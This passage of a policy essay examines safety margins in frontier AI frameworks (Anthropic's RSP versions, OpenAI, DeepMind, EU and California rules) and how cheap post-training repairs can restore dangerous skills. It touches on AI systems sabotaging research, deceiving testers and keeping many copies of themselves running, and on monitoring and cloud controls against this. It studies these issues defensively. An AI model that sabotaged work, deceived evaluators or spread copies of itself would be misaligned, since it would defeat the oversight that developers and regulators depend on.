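This threshold concerns the speed of research, and crossing it doesn't show that a model can sabotage anything. But research ability is the skill that a company repairs on purpose, and the developer and an outside evaluator with access to private data still couldn't agree confidently on where the threshold was. A company would need better measurements than these to remove a model from sensitive work at exactly the right moment.

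### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic has published its rules since 2023, so it is possible to see what happened to an explicit margin:

| Version | Repairs it counts | Size of the margin | When to reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Best known methods costing under 1% of training | Sixfold, in effective compute | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months |
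| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Those available to realistic attackers | No number | After a fourfold rise, or 6 months of improvements |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | No fixed list | No number | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analysis for some new models |

Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing that would have produced the same model without improvements in training methods. It lets a company measure a better method and a larger training run on the same scale.

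The 1% rule in version 1.0 was close to what Davidson and colleagues later recommended. A model counted as dangerous if it already had a dangerous skill or could gain one through fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools or prompting for less than 1% of its training cost. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, which would put the limit at $500,000. The rule would have covered most of the methods in their survey, but not the fine-tuning on scientific text that took about 10% of the original compute.

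However, a percentage of training costs doesn't track what an attacker can spend. If training costs rise to $1 billion, 1% becomes $10 million, but a lone attacker has no more money than before. A government could spend far more than 1% on a stolen model. The rule also counted only methods that Anthropic knew about at the time, while a thief could wait for better ones. Anthropic partly acknowledged this, saying it saw a small risk that a stolen model could survive and spread after new improvements, and that the size of those improvements was difficult to estimate.

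The sixfold buffer was meant to keep training from overshooting the danger level between tests. A rough calculation shows that it left little room for repairs. If a model's effective compute rose fourfold between tests, and better post-training methods added the equivalent of a threefold increase per year, three months of those methods would add a factor of 1.32. The total increase would be 5.3-fold, just inside the buffer. With six months between tests, it would be 6.9-fold and exceed the buffer.

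Anthropic dropped both numbers in version 2.0, and lengthened the interval to six months because testing every three months had left too little time to improve the tests. It explained in the policy's changelog that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise buffer. The company had also struggled to follow its own rules. It disclosed that some early tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It thought the resulting risk was minimal.

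The replacement was vaguer about the size of the margin but more specific about who might make the repair. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or a large amount of custom infrastructure. Testers had to assume that somebody might steal the weights. They had to use a version of the model without safety training and consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting within a realistic attacker's resources. They also had to informally forecast how much these methods would improve before the next round of tests.

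At minimum, the policy required basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Testers had to consider further fine-tuning, but the policy didn't explicitly require them to train the model on the dangerous task. Clymer and colleagues regard such training as the gold standard for showing that a model lacks a skill.

Version 2.2 did have one very good rule. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Uncertainty about repairs therefore counted in favour of stronger safeguards.

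Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.1 (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. An early argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations" if the risk is still "merely plausible". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the policy says developers should add other evidence, such as monitoring, restrictions on what the model can reach, and tests of whether the model tends to deceive people. Version 3.4 keeps this wording, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as the current version on 2 December 2026.

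This seems a sensible description of how a missing skill can support a safety argument. It can be the main support at first, but later the argument has to rest mainly on something else. The policy gives no test for when a risk stops being merely plausible, though, so a company could rely on the missing skill for too long. The passage is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but won't promise to regardless of what competitors do. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

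### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies have also moved away from fixed numbers. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It called for early-warning tests with a safety buffer large enough to cover the time between rounds of testing. The 2025 version kept the buffer and the use of suitable scaffolds in testing, but replaced the fixed schedule with regular testing and an alert threshold, which the company could adjust if progress sped up.

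Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, testers should use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, to approximate what a capable attacker could get from it. They should also match their methods to the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to publish the weights. OpenAI reassesses its tests as methods change.

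OpenAI's approach handles access better than Anthropic's original 1% rule did, because the same model can need a different test for each way of releasing it. An outsider can't learn from either framework how large a safety margin would be enough.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring the kind of margin that Davidson and colleagues wanted. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories have to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and for safeguards that might fail, but the Code doesn't specify its size. Signatories' testers should also draw out as much of a model's ability as realistic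 misusers could.

A separate EU guideline, from July 2025, covers people who modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, they become providers, with their own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

Almost none of the repairs in earlier sections would come near this threshold. The longest retraining of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, so someone could repeat it 600 times before reaching a third. The fine-tune in *s1* would have to be more than 2,600 times larger to get there.

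For a model with systemic risk, the guideline uses a third of 10²⁵ calculations if the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original took. At the price Wei and colleagues paid for H100 chips, that much compute would cost more than $4 million even if the chips ran at full speed throughout.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A limit of 0.01% would catch retraining of the filtered models, but it would also catch huge numbers of harmless fine-tunes by small companies and students. Scaffolds, search tools and retrieved documents need no training compute, so no training threshold could catch them.

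The one-third rule makes more sense as a way to decide who should document a heavily modified model. Putting the duties of a major AI developer on everyone who trains a small adapter would be unreasonable. But the rule leaves cheap repairs to the original provider, who has to anticipate them before release, and to whatever laws apply to the person who misuses the result.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a similar limitation. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Fine-tuning that adds 0.1% to the total will rarely move a model across that threshold, even if it supplies the one skill the model lacked. The law does better on models that stay inside a company. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal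 use, so the law also covers a company that repairs its own research model.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a company the law would regulate. The speed limits are the most relevant to a research model, because they would apply to repairs that make AI better at building AI.

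### Whether a guess is better than nothing

The main argument for safety margins is that they give developers time to add safeguards. If a model is two repairs away from being dangerous, a developer that notices the first repair can add safeguards before anyone makes the second. Without a margin, the developer may first learn of the danger from an attack.

Outsiders can also test a margin if the developer states it clearly. Suppose a company claims that a certain kind of group, with a certain amount of money and time, could not make its model dangerous. An outside group can try to do it within those limits. If it succeeds, the claim was wrong, and the result shows by how much. A claim that the model is "sufficiently far" from danger is much harder to prove wrong.

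The obvious objection to safety margins is that nobody knows how large they should be. The typical gains in the survey, from fivefold to thirtyfold, would use up most or all of a sixfold margin if a new method produced them after testing. A company could also choose a margin that lets it release its next model, then present that number as scientific. Anthropic's reason for abandoning its number was fair.

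I think a rough number is still useful, as long as the developer uses it to decide when to test again or add safeguards, rather than to conclude that the model will stay safe. The rule in version 2.2 that put the burden of proof on the company would work well alongside it, because a developer that couldn't defend its number would have to strengthen its safeguards.

### Measures beyond the model

If much of the danger comes from what people add to a model, rules that apply only to the model will miss it. Regulators could require tests of the whole system that a company sells, including its scaffold, tools and access to data. These tests would catch a coding agent whose developers had given it a skill that the underlying model lacked, but not a scaffold that somebody built at home.

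Rules could also apply to the company as a whole. A company may change a research model internally without ever turning it into a new product, so a check before release would come too late or not at all. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up. A pause on release doesn't by itself stop the company from repairing those models for its own use.

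The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would be more useful here, because they would have access similar to employees' and could see a repair as staff made it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. Under version 3.4, Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. These logs could show which weaknesses the company had fixed since the last safety assessment.

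Outside checks would also help show whether safeguards are in place. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats by contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. However carefully the company had tested the model, a safety argument that assumed the filters covered everyone would have been wrong for those eleven months.

Cloud companies are another possible point of control, because many people who fine-tune a large model or run thousands of agents rent the computers to do it. A cloud company could check its customers' identities, keep records and close the account of someone who was clearly misusing a model. It would have more trouble recognising a dangerous repair. Wei and colleagues improved a hacking agent using only eight chip-hours, which would look like any other small job, and inspecting the contents of every such job would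 seriously intrude on customers' privacy. Cloud controls are more promising against harms that need a lot of computing for a long time, such as an AI system trying to keep many copies of itself running, though they still can't stop someone who owns the chips.
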